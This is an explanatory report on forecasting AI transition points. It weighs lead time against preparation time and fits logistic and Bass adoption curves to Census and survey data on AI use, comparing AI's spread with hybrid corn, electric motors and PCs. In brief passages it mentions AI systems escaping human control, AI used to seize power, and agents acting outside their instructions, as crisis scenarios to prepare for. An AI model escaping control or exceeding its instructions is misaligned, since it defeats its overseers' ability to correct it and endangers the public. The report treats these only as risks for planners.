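# Forecasting transition points in AI, and the case for preparing before they arrive

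## What a transition point is and how much warning preparation needs

Forecasting transition points in artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting when AI systems will become capable enough, or common enough, to disrupt arrangements that people made for a world without them. People at think tanks, universities, AI companies and forecasting websites do this by surveying experts, pooling the estimates of volunteer forecasters, extending measured trends and modeling how AI's abilities depend on computing power. Governments and firms want these forecasts because new laws, vaccines, software repairs and retraining schemes take months or years to put in place, and the work has to start well before the harm does.

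A *transition point* is the moment a capability or its use crosses a level at which institutions built for the earlier state stop working well. For example, a bank that recognises its telephone customers by their voices has a check that works while voices are hard to copy. The check fails once a cheap program can copy them, even though the bank has changed nothing. A *capability transition* is a transition in what the best AI systems can do, such as the arrival of the first system that copies a stranger's voice well enough to fool the bank. A *deployment transition* is a transition in how widely and deeply people use AI, such as the point at which ordinary fraudsters routinely copy voices. The thefts that follow are a *known crisis*, which is a harmful consequence of a type people foresee without knowing when it will happen or how large it will be.

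Real changes are less clear-cut than this. In *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the research organisation Forethought grants that AI's effects will mostly build up continuously, several at a time and at different speeds, but defends thresholds as a useful way to picture them. The bank's losses would rise gradually for a while before anyone abandoned the voice check. Any date for a transition point therefore depends partly on which threshold the forecaster chooses.

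It also depends on which transition the forecaster has in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND with prose largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, divides the path into stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then enters widely used products, and later its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. So a researcher may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 while an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right.

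### Type, order and date

A forecast can give an event's type, its order relative to other events, or its date, and people often know the type decades before they can defend a date. In 1979 Patrick Suppes, a pioneer of teaching by computer, predicted that students would hold Socratic dialogues with a computer tutor by 2020 or shortly afterwards. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quoted the forecast when such tutors were still research programs that followed hand-written rules. Suppes had the type right four decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and his date was close too, but one accurate date proves little because people remember the accurate ones.

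Forethought gives an example of a less successful forecast. A 1991 argument for hypertext publishing, in which links join documents across a network, identified the right type of technology. Although the argument was meant to be optimistic, its author thought hypertext would struggle to reach as many readers as serious books do. The World Wide Web had passed that mark by the end of the decade.

Order matters because early changes alter the world in which later ones arrive. Forethought argues that if AI systems that do AI research set off a very rapid gain in ability while everything else looks much as it does now, the most useful preparation would be for automating safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown. If AI transforms the economy first, governments may be struggling to keep up by the time the most capable systems arrive, and legal rules for AI agents (systems that carry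 out tasks on their own) deserve more of the early effort. Forethought concludes that knowing the order would guide action at least as much as knowing the dates, though it calls order a hard question, like timing. Where the order is clear, the first event can serve as a warning of the second, even if the dates are uncertain.

Forecast dates are much less stable. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060. In a survey a year later, it was 2047. A planner whose schedule relied on the earlier survey would have lost 13 years of expected warning within a year.

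### The condition on lead time

*Lead time* is the time from when a forecast becomes credible enough to act on to when the predicted transition happens. *Preparation time* is the time from a decision to prepare to when the protection is in place. Preparation here means what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls "societal adaptation", which is lowering the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The bank prepares by replacing its voice check, which helps no matter how many fraudsters have the program.

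Preparation for an AI transition succeeds only if it takes less time than the warning provides. How early and accurate a forecast must be therefore depends on the measure being prepared, and a forecast that is wrong by a year may be good enough for one measure but useless for another.

Some invented numbers show how it works. A measure needs 24 months, and the forecast that would justify it becomes credible 12 months before the event. Even if the decision comes the same day, the protection arrives 12 months late. There are three ways to close the gap:

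- Forecast earlier, so that the warning becomes credible more than 24 months ahead.
- Prepare faster. If 15 of the 24 months go on drafting, hiring and purchasing that need no date, an agency can do that part in advance and have only nine months left to go when the warning comes.
- Delay the event by more than 12 months.

If the forecast comes five months earlier and the event four months later, the lead time increases to 21 months. If the measure also takes four months less to prepare, preparation takes 20 months, so the three changes together leave enough time.

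In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner applies two of these remedies to dangerous capabilities. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading system and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*. Better forecasts let defenders start sooner, and limits on release delay wide availability. She doubts that limits can hold for long, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. What once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. On this view, delay gives defenders limited extra time, and its value depends on how they use it. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast or the defences are very hard to build. She also confines the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation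 would work against AI systems that escape human control.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, paired possible government responses with crisis scenarios and judged whether a government could carry out each response in the time the scenario allowed. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that it could not unless it had prepared beforehand. The gap looked worst in scenarios where AI systems escape control or someone uses AI to seize power, while existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis. The study is weak evidence on the details because the researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. But it does suggest that a government that waits for a crisis to begin before preparing will have too little time for most responses.

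Official planning can create the same shortage of warning time. Mengesha and colleagues note that the United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a risk enters such an assessment two years before it arrives, there is no spare time for the 24-month measure.

Even with enough lead time, preparation can fail if the protection does not fit the event. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations built around it did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Lead time starts at the credible forecast, but preparation time starts only at the decision to prepare, so lead time must exceed the delay before the decision plus the preparation time. If lead time is 36 months and a measure takes 24 months to prepare, 14 months of argument before the decision would make the protection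 two months late.

### Forecasts as probabilities

Forecasters spread their belief over many dates, rather than the single date assumed so far, and a *probabilistic forecast* states that spread. Its *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. An *80% interval* usually runs from the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. For example, a hypothetical forecast might have a median of six years from now and an 80% interval from two years to sixteen. The long stretch after the median is typical of forecasts about technology, because an unforeseen obstacle can delay an event by decades, but the event can't happen earlier than today.

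If *F*(*t*) is the chance that the event has happened by time *t*, and work on a measure that takes *P* years starts in year *s*, the chance that the protection comes too late is *F*(*s* + *P*). Suppose a forecast has a median of six years but puts the chance at 30% by year four. A two-year measure started in year two would be finished two years before the median date, but would still have a 30% chance of coming too late.

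| Work starts | Protection in place | Chance that the event came first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 2 | 10% |
| Year 2 | Year 4 | 30% |
| Year 4 | Year 6 | 50% |

A planner who times the work to finish at the median date has an even chance of being late. Planners therefore need the *early tail*, the dates well before the median to which the forecaster still gives some probability. For a planner who will tolerate only a one-in-ten chance of being late, the two-year figure sets the deadline. The drawback of starting now is that the protection may go unused for fourteen years or longer. How much that matters depends on what the protection costs to maintain and how bad the crisis would be.

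All of this assumes that the forecaster is *well calibrated*, meaning that events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and her 80% intervals contain the outcome about four times in five. Overconfidence matters most in the tail. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only half of all outcomes, and the misses fall evenly on both sides, then a quarter of events arrive before the early end of the interval, and the first row of the table should read 25%. Calibration alone is not enough, because a well-calibrated forecaster can still give intervals too wide to plan around.

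Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has a track record of predicting an event that has never happened. Sarma and colleagues make this point about AGI. They warn that good calibration on short-term questions, which the forecasting platform Metaculus has shown, does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. As a partial remedy, they suggest running forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which resolve soon enough to score.

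### Two older ideas about warning

In 2004 the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins coined the term *predictable surprise* for harm that arrives despite good warning. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) defines it as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. He counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as one. The US government knew of a 1994 hijacking in which terrorists tried to turn an airliner into a missile against the Eiffel Tower, of a failed 1995 plot to hijack eleven airliners, and of lax screening at American airports. Nobody knew the date, the targets or the number of planes, but the government could have improved screening without knowing them. Bazerman blames cognitive, organisational and political barriers. The cognitive barriers include unrealistic optimism,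 heavy discounting of the future and a reluctance to pay for protection against something one has never seen happen. Such barriers delay decisions after a credible forecast, so even a long lead time can run out.

The label is easy to apply too freely. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes how people can judge an event predictable in hindsight when it seemed unpredictable beforehand. A list of warnings that came true also leaves out those that did not. A fair test therefore needs warnings recorded at the time, and some cases pass it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research by Borer, Twining and Burkett which found that US intelligence had produced unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American leaders, who were pursuing other policies, did not widely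 recognise it.

The other idea comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, whose 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* set out what others now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, which engineers could easily have altered in 1908, when nobody could foresee leaded petrol or smog. The dilemma makes the lead-time condition hard to meet early on, because there is no credible forecast, and later, because preparation takes longer as other technologies and habits come to depend on the new one.

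Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless and advised making decisions that are easy to reverse. Croy objects that keeping decisions reversible costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes to come. He argues that prediction is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. AI also has some effects that are easy to foresee and others that are hard. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites earlier research that found many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Better forecasts of timing would not have helped with those risks.

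Other harms from AI were also identified in advance, including help with biological weapons, AI that can carry out cyber-attacks, agents that act outside their instructions, and the loss of entry-level jobs. Preparing for each of these four depends on having enough lead time, and they are unlikely to come with the same amount of warning. Sarma and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, so safety measures have to keep pace with what the best systems can do. Labour policy can respond to economic effects as they appear, which leaves more time to observe and adjust.

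## The mathematics of adoption curves and how early they can be dated

Many technologies spread along an *S-curve*. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a *ceiling*, which may be well below 100% of possible users. The *inflection point* is when adoption grows fastest. If AI follows such a curve, a planner could fit one to the adoption data so far and use it to estimate the date of a deployment transition, such as the month in which half of all firms use AI. But very different curves can fit the same early data.

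### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-curve is the *logistic*. If *F* is the share of firms or people using a technology at time *t*, and *L* is the ceiling, then

d*F*/d*t* = *kF*(1 − *F*/*L*)

Growth is proportional to the number of users, because they spread the technology to others, and to the room left below the ceiling. The constant *k* sets the speed. The solution is

*F*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

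where *t*₀ is the inflection point, which comes exactly halfway to the ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*k* years.

The logistic curve can't explain where the first users come from, since growth is zero when *F* is zero. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model of consumer durables that deals with this:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so it always ends at 1. 1 − *F* is the share who have not yet adopted, and *p* + *qF* is the yearly rate at which they do. The constant *p* represents outside influence, such as advertising, which works from the first day, and *q* represents imitation, which gets stronger as adopters become more common. When *p* is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic.

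To find the inflection point, multiply out the right-hand side to get *p* + (*q* − *p*)*F* − *qF*². This is largest when *F* = (*q* − *p*)/2*q*. A technology that starts with no adopters follows the path

*F*(*t*) = (1 − exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*))

and it reaches the level of fastest growth at time *t*\* = ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*).

Suppose *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. At launch, people who have not yet adopted the product do so at a rate of 3% a year. Once half the eventual adopters have it, the rate is 0.03 + 0.19, or 22% a year. The ratio *q*/*p* is 12.67 and its logarithm is 2.54, so growth peaks after 2.54/0.41 = 6.2 years, when 0.35/0.76 = 46% of eventual adopters have adopted. If *q* were no larger than *p*, growth would be fastest at launch and the curve would have no S shape.

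### Why early readings fit many curves

Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential: *F* ≈ *L* exp(−*kt*₀) × exp(*kt*). The ceiling *L* and the inflection point *t*₀ appear only in the product *L* exp(−*kt*₀), so a forecaster can double the ceiling, move the inflection point later by ln(2)/*k* years, and get the same early curve. Evidence about the ceiling comes from the slowdown in growth. The percentage growth rate of the number of users is *k*(1 − *F*/*L*), which falls steadily and has halved by the inflection point. Early on, that fall is small and hard to distinguish from survey noise.

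AI use among American firms is a good example. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. (The Bureau broadened its question that November, so earlier readings belong to a different curve.) Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln(*F*/(*L* − *F*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

which is a straight line in time and crosses zero at the inflection point. Once the forecaster picks a ceiling, two readings fix the line.

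With a ceiling of 100%, the two values are ln(18/82) = −1.516 and ln(22/78) = −1.266. The line has risen by 0.251 in eight months, or 0.0313 a month, and must rise another 1.266 to reach zero, the inflection point. At that rate, it takes about 40 months from July 2026, which puts the inflection point around the end of 2029.

With a ceiling of 40%, the values are ln(18/22) = −0.201 and ln(22/18) = +0.201. The line crossed zero halfway between the readings, so adoption was growing fastest around March 2026 and has been slowing since.

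| Assumed ceiling | Inflection point | Forecast for July 2027 | Forecast for July 2028 | Forecast for July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | End of 2029 | 29.1% | 37.4% | 46.6% |
| 60% | Autumn 2027 | 28.6% | 35.3% | 41.5% |
| 40% | March 2026 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 35.3% |

All three curves pass through both readings. A year later, the highest and lowest are only a point and a half apart, although their inflection points differ by more than three and a half years. The survey is too noisy to distinguish them quickly. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), readings hovered between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. If the true figure for July had been 21%, the inflection point under a 100% ceiling would move to early 2031, and if it had been 23%, to early 2029.

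The yearly gain is the most direct sign of where the ceiling lies. Between July 2027 and July 2028, use would rise by about eight percentage points if the ceiling is 100% and by four to five if it is 40%. Regular readings on the same question should therefore distinguish the two ceilings by around mid-2028.

Firms' plans are available sooner, but they cover too short a period. Early in 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that use matched this by the end of June. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives a similar result for late 2025, when over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% later said they were. Firms were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by over a quarter and it grew by 14%. Even perfectly accurate six-month plans would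 barely help estimate the ceiling, because six months after July 2026 the curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% differ by only half a percentage point.

Large firms may give an earlier signal of where adoption will level off because they are further along. Survey data to August 2026, charted in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, show about a fifth of the smallest firms using AI and more than a third of the largest. If use among large firms flattened below half, a 100% ceiling for all firms would be hard to defend. Continued growth among large firms would be weaker evidence about the overall ceiling, since most firms are small and may have a lower one.

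The ceiling also depends on what the survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. A forecaster who takes the ceiling from one of these measures and the readings from another will get a meaningless date.

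### How large the errors have been

Researchers had documented this instability long before anyone applied the curves to AI. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted that studies using the Bass model often estimated a ceiling close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, progressively adding later observations. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, *q* fell by 10% and *p* rose by 15%.

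To test whether the estimates changed only because the Bass model was wrong for the twelve innovations, Van den Bulte and Lilien also fitted the model to data simulated from a true Bass process. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts. In conditions typical of marketing data, the fit could underestimate the ceiling and *p* by 20% and overestimate *q* by 30%. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations and how far adoption still was from its ceiling. More flexible models did not solve the problem, since the extra parameters made the drift worse in six innovations.

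Suppose the true ceiling in the earlier example is 50% of households, with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, and these errors produce a fitted ceiling of 40%, *p* = 0.024 and *q* = 0.494. The estimated inflection point is then 5.8 years after launch instead of 6.2, which is a tolerable error. But the fitted curve never reaches 42% of households, though the true curve does after ten and a half years. An error in the ceiling does the most harm to forecasts of high thresholds, and a transition point may well be a high threshold.

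Forecasters can't add a fixed correction to the ceiling either. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* used simulated data and twelve real adoption series to show that the estimates can drift in either direction, depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is. That is hard to judge from the early part of the curve.

For the logistic curve, Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the S-curve, and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives 95% for much the same result.)

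Using the rule early is circular, because you have to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. At 22% adoption, American firms are past halfway if the ceiling is 40% and less than a quarter of the way if it is 100%. Even where the rule applies, a 20% error in the ceiling is large. If the best estimate is 40%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 32% to 48%, and the two Census readings would then put the inflection point anywhere from July 2025 to November 2026.

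Modis, who has fitted logistic curves for decades and believes in them, agrees that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. To correct for this, he runs several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He told critics that this was within the expected error. That is a fair defence of the method, but planners who use it should then expect misses of that size.

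### Attempts to fit curves to AI

To project how AI agents will affect 236 occupations, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, fitted a logistic curve to nine annual readings of company AI use, from 2017 to 2025, in surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. The speed *k* was 0.25 a year, and the curve accounted for 70% of the variation in the readings (an R-squared of 0.70). That is a poor fit for a smooth curve through nine points, and they acknowledge that company adoption did not follow a clean S-curve in those years. The fit to AI's share of job advertisements was worse, with an R-squared of 0.39, a *k* of 0.13 and an inflection point in 2030. A forecast by the research firm Gartner for AI agents in business software implied a *k* of about 2.1.

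These series measure different things, so they need not agree, but anyone who wants one speed for "AI adoption" has to choose among them. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 34 years with *k* at 0.13, 18 years at 0.25 and two years at 2.1. Gupta and Kumar chose 0.85 for the San Francisco Bay Area, which means 71% of the occupations there cross their threshold for moderate risk by 2027. The figure is 2.5% with *k* at 0.40 and 87% at 1.20. The ranking of regions stayed the same in every case, so the model is more informative about where disruption comes first than about when it comes.

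All of these fits assume that adoption only rises. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a model in which it can collapse. The model has ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. Demand for each one grows logistically towards its own ceiling, and growth in linked technologies raises that ceiling. Supply uses up demand, sales attract investment, and investment creates more supply. When investment and diffusion between technologies are low, demand overshoots a little and settles. When the diffusion rate was raised fivefold and investment was left unchanged, demand went through irregular booms and busts and eventually fell to zero. Two runs that began almost identically soon diverged, which would make the date of any bust unpredictable even for someone who knew the model exactly.

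Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate the behaviour and did not calibrate them to the AI market. They compared the model with a real boom and bust only visually, using trading in non-fungible tokens (NFTs, a kind of digital collectible). The model therefore gives no probability that AI adoption will crash, but it is a reason to be careful with a flat or falling series, which may be a temporary bust in a market whose ceiling is still rising. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, describe a simpler mechanism for a dip, in which people who tried a tool for its novelty stop using it before enough others have found it useful. Their main test series is synthetic, so this too is only a possibility.

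*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a technology's qualities, rather than its early adoption figures, can predict how many people own it. A sample of 678 American adults rated 65 consumer technologies in 2022 on qualities that included usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social influence. The researchers predicted ownership of each technology with a model fitted to the other 64. Predictions based only on years since launch were off by an average of 14.4 percentage points. Adding the human ratings cut the error to 12.0 points, and ratings by the language model Claude Opus 4.7 cut it to 7.1.

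The language model's advantage should be treated with some caution because it gave its ratings in 2026, when it could already have known which products had succeeded. Vartanova and colleagues compared older and newer versions of the models and found no sign that this knowledge shaped the ratings, but they could not run the check on the 65 technologies themselves. More importantly for dating, the ratings hardly affected the accuracy of forecasts of how ownership changed from 2022 to 2025. A forecast from age and 2022 ownership was off by 2.56 points, and adding the ratings left the error between 2.55 and 2.61. This was a weak test, since ownership of most of the technologies barely changed in those three years. Ratings like these might one day give a rough idea of how widely a new product will eventually be adopted, which would help with the ceiling problem, but so far they have not helped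 predict how fast it will get there.

### When the ceiling moves

A ceiling reflects what a technology can do at its current price. If the technology improves, people who had no use for it may find one, and a new S-curve starts on top of the old one. Roman and Bertolotti point to microprocessors, whose clock speeds levelled off before multi-core designs allowed further growth. AI models have been improving while firms adopt them, so a fixed ceiling is a doubtful assumption. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) instead models company adoption as three successive logistic waves, with a ceiling that rises with AI capability. However, Barr set many of the scores himself and describes the calibration as illustrative.

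The firms example shows how a change in the ceiling can shift the date of fastest growth. Suppose the 40% ceiling is correct for now. Growth peaks in March 2026, and by July 2028 use stands at 32% and is rising by only 0.3 percentage points a month. Then a better generation of systems doubles the ceiling to 80%. With *k* unchanged, growth triples at once to nearly one point a month, and adoption reaches a second inflection point around March 2029. A forecaster who had fitted the first curve perfectly would have wrongly told planners that the period of fastest growth was over.

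Adoption data give little warning of this. Modis's rule for a smooth succession is that the new curve is about 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete, and the new growth is then hardly visible in the total. Any warning would have to come from the technology itself, so a forecast of deployment over several years depends on a forecast of capability.

### What a curve can date, and from what stage

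Forecasters can use an adoption curve to date a threshold quite early if it is only slightly above the latest reading, because the ceiling makes little difference over a short distance. On the Census readings, use by American firms would pass 30% around September 2027 if the ceiling is 100% and around the start of 2028 if it is 40%. Noise is a larger problem, since a one-point error in the July reading could move the date for a 100% ceiling to spring 2027 or spring 2028, though averaging more readings would reduce that effect. The lead time is about nine to twenty months, which is enough to prepare a measure that takes six months but not one that takes 24.

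Higher thresholds can't be dated until later, because their dates depend on the ceiling. Use would pass 50% at the end of 2029 with a ceiling of 100%, in the spring of 2031 with a ceiling of 60%, and never with a ceiling of 40%. A forecaster can narrow down the ceiling only after growth has visibly slowed for long enough to rule out noise. That is usually some time after the inflection point, when about half the eventual adopters are already using the technology. The forecaster can then use the curve to date the approach to the ceiling, provided the technology stops improving, but a government preparing for widespread use would have needed the date years earlier.

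Adoption curves cannot date capability transitions, because a system that does not yet exist has no users to count. Early in a technology's adoption, its own data are not enough to estimate the curve's speed and ceiling, so forecasters usually take them from the record of earlier technologies.

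## How long adoption took in the past, and how fast AI is spreading

Forecasters who use an older technology to estimate how fast AI will be adopted can get very different answers depending on which one they choose. Hybrid corn took over Iowa's fields in about four years, while electric motors took about four decades to supply half the mechanical power in American factories. Economists have explained much of this difference, and their explanations are more useful for forecasting AI adoption than the time spans themselves.

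### What held earlier technologies back

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed, state by state and in 132 smaller districts. Iowa went from 10% to 90% in about four years in the late 1930s. Alabama started about a decade later, moved at about half the speed and levelled off at a lower share. Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference. Seed bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so seed companies had to develop new varieties for each region, and they started where they expected to sell the most. Part of Alabama's delay therefore came from suppliers, before its farmers had seed worth adopting. Once suitable seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where it raised their earnings more.

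The delay with electric motors came after they were on sale. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, noted that motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about 17 years after the first central power stations opened. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced only the engine with a motor, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came from fitting a motor to each machine. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines laid out in the order of the work, and one department could stop without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked.

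Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. In David's statistical analysis, growth in motor capacity accounted for about half of that acceleration. He was writing for economists who wondered why computers had not yet raised productivity, and American productivity growth did pick up a few years later, from about 1995. With both motors and computers, the economic effect came long after the machines were introduced, though two cases are not enough to establish a general rule.

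Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why productivity statistics can mislead while firms adapt to a new technology. Suppose a firm makes 100 units a year and moves 5% of its staff from production to redesigning how it works. It now makes 95 units with the same paid hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the staff are creating valuable procedures and skills. When they return to production, output rises to 110. Measured productivity now overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on an investment that the accounts never recorded. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

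"The Productivity J-Curve" uses stock-market values to estimate the investment missing from official accounts. If a dollar of computer equipment went with much more than a dollar of extra market value, the paper treats the excess as unrecorded assets. After this adjustment for computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The result depends on share prices reflecting real assets rather than investors' enthusiasm. Unrecorded investment also makes flat productivity figures hard to interpret, because firms that ignore a technology can look the same as firms that are rebuilding around it.

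By at least one measure, adoption has sped up over the past two centuries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years, but it was much shorter for newer inventions such as the personal computer (PC) and the internet. Arrival is only the start of the S-curve, however. In later work, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries had converged, while the gap in how intensively people used each technology had widened. A technology's fast arrival in a country is therefore weak evidence that people there will quickly come to use it intensively.

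### How many workers and firms use AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, reached workers at least as quickly as the PC did. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans with questions modelled on those a US government survey asked about computers in 1984. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC launched, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched, 27% used generative AI for theirs.

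AI adoption at work is now well ahead of computer adoption at the same stage. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Alan Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) put computer use at work at about 37% in 1989, eight years after the IBM PC. Generative AI reached that level in the summer of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT.

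Use outside work has grown faster still. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40% of adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and the PC after three. By the second quarter of 2026, the share using it for any purpose had reached 61.8%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

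These comparisons are rough. The 25% of workers in 1984 included people who used terminals connected to large computers rather than PCs, so the PC itself spread more slowly than the figure suggests. The AI figures have also been revised. The Harvard Gazette put the share using AI at work in August 2024 at 28%, but the quarterly series now gives 33% for that quarter, a difference equal to about nine months of growth. Surveys also disagree about whether AI use at work is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one recent survey found a fall, while Gallup and Bick et al. found continued rises.

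OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users worldwide in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. On these rounded numbers, ChatGPT gained about 50 million users a month up to October 2025 and less than half that afterwards. That could mean ChatGPT has passed its inflection point, though people moving to rival products would also slow its growth.

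Measured AI adoption is lower among firms than among workers, partly because of how surveys have questioned firms. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so firms that used it only for marketing or accounts could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Even the new figure may be low. A European survey that lists eight specific AI technologies finds five times as many firms using AI for any purpose as for production alone. If the same ratio held in America, 34% of firms would have been using AI in early 2025, about twice the share found with the new question.

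Since the change, the Census figure has risen from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to a table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. That is already above every curve fitted earlier to the July reading. The Bureau then reworded the question again, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The first two readings under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the rewording had no obvious effect.

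Large firms have adopted AI faster. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October 2026, averaged over six surveys, up from around 30% at the start of the year. A chart from September 2025 had appeared to show AI use falling among large firms, but a planner who concluded that it had peaked would have been wrong within months.

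### One transition, several dates

The date at which a quarter of the economy uses AI depends on what counts as use. A worker can start using a chatbot right away. Her firm has to choose a supplier, check the security and pay for licences before it formally counts as a user, and it may do all that without changing anyone's job. Reorganising the work takes even longer, because someone has to decide which tasks the software will do, who checks them and what the staff do instead.

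| What the survey counts | Latest reading | When it reached 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 61.8%, spring 2026 | By August 2024 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45.2%, spring 2026 | By August 2024 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7%, October 2026 | By early 2026 |
| All firms with employees | 25.0%, November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI daily | 12%, November 2025 | Not by November 2025 |

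Allen found that fewer than a third of the people using AI at work had used it every day in the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that for more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who perform the task use AI to do it. But for fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of them do.

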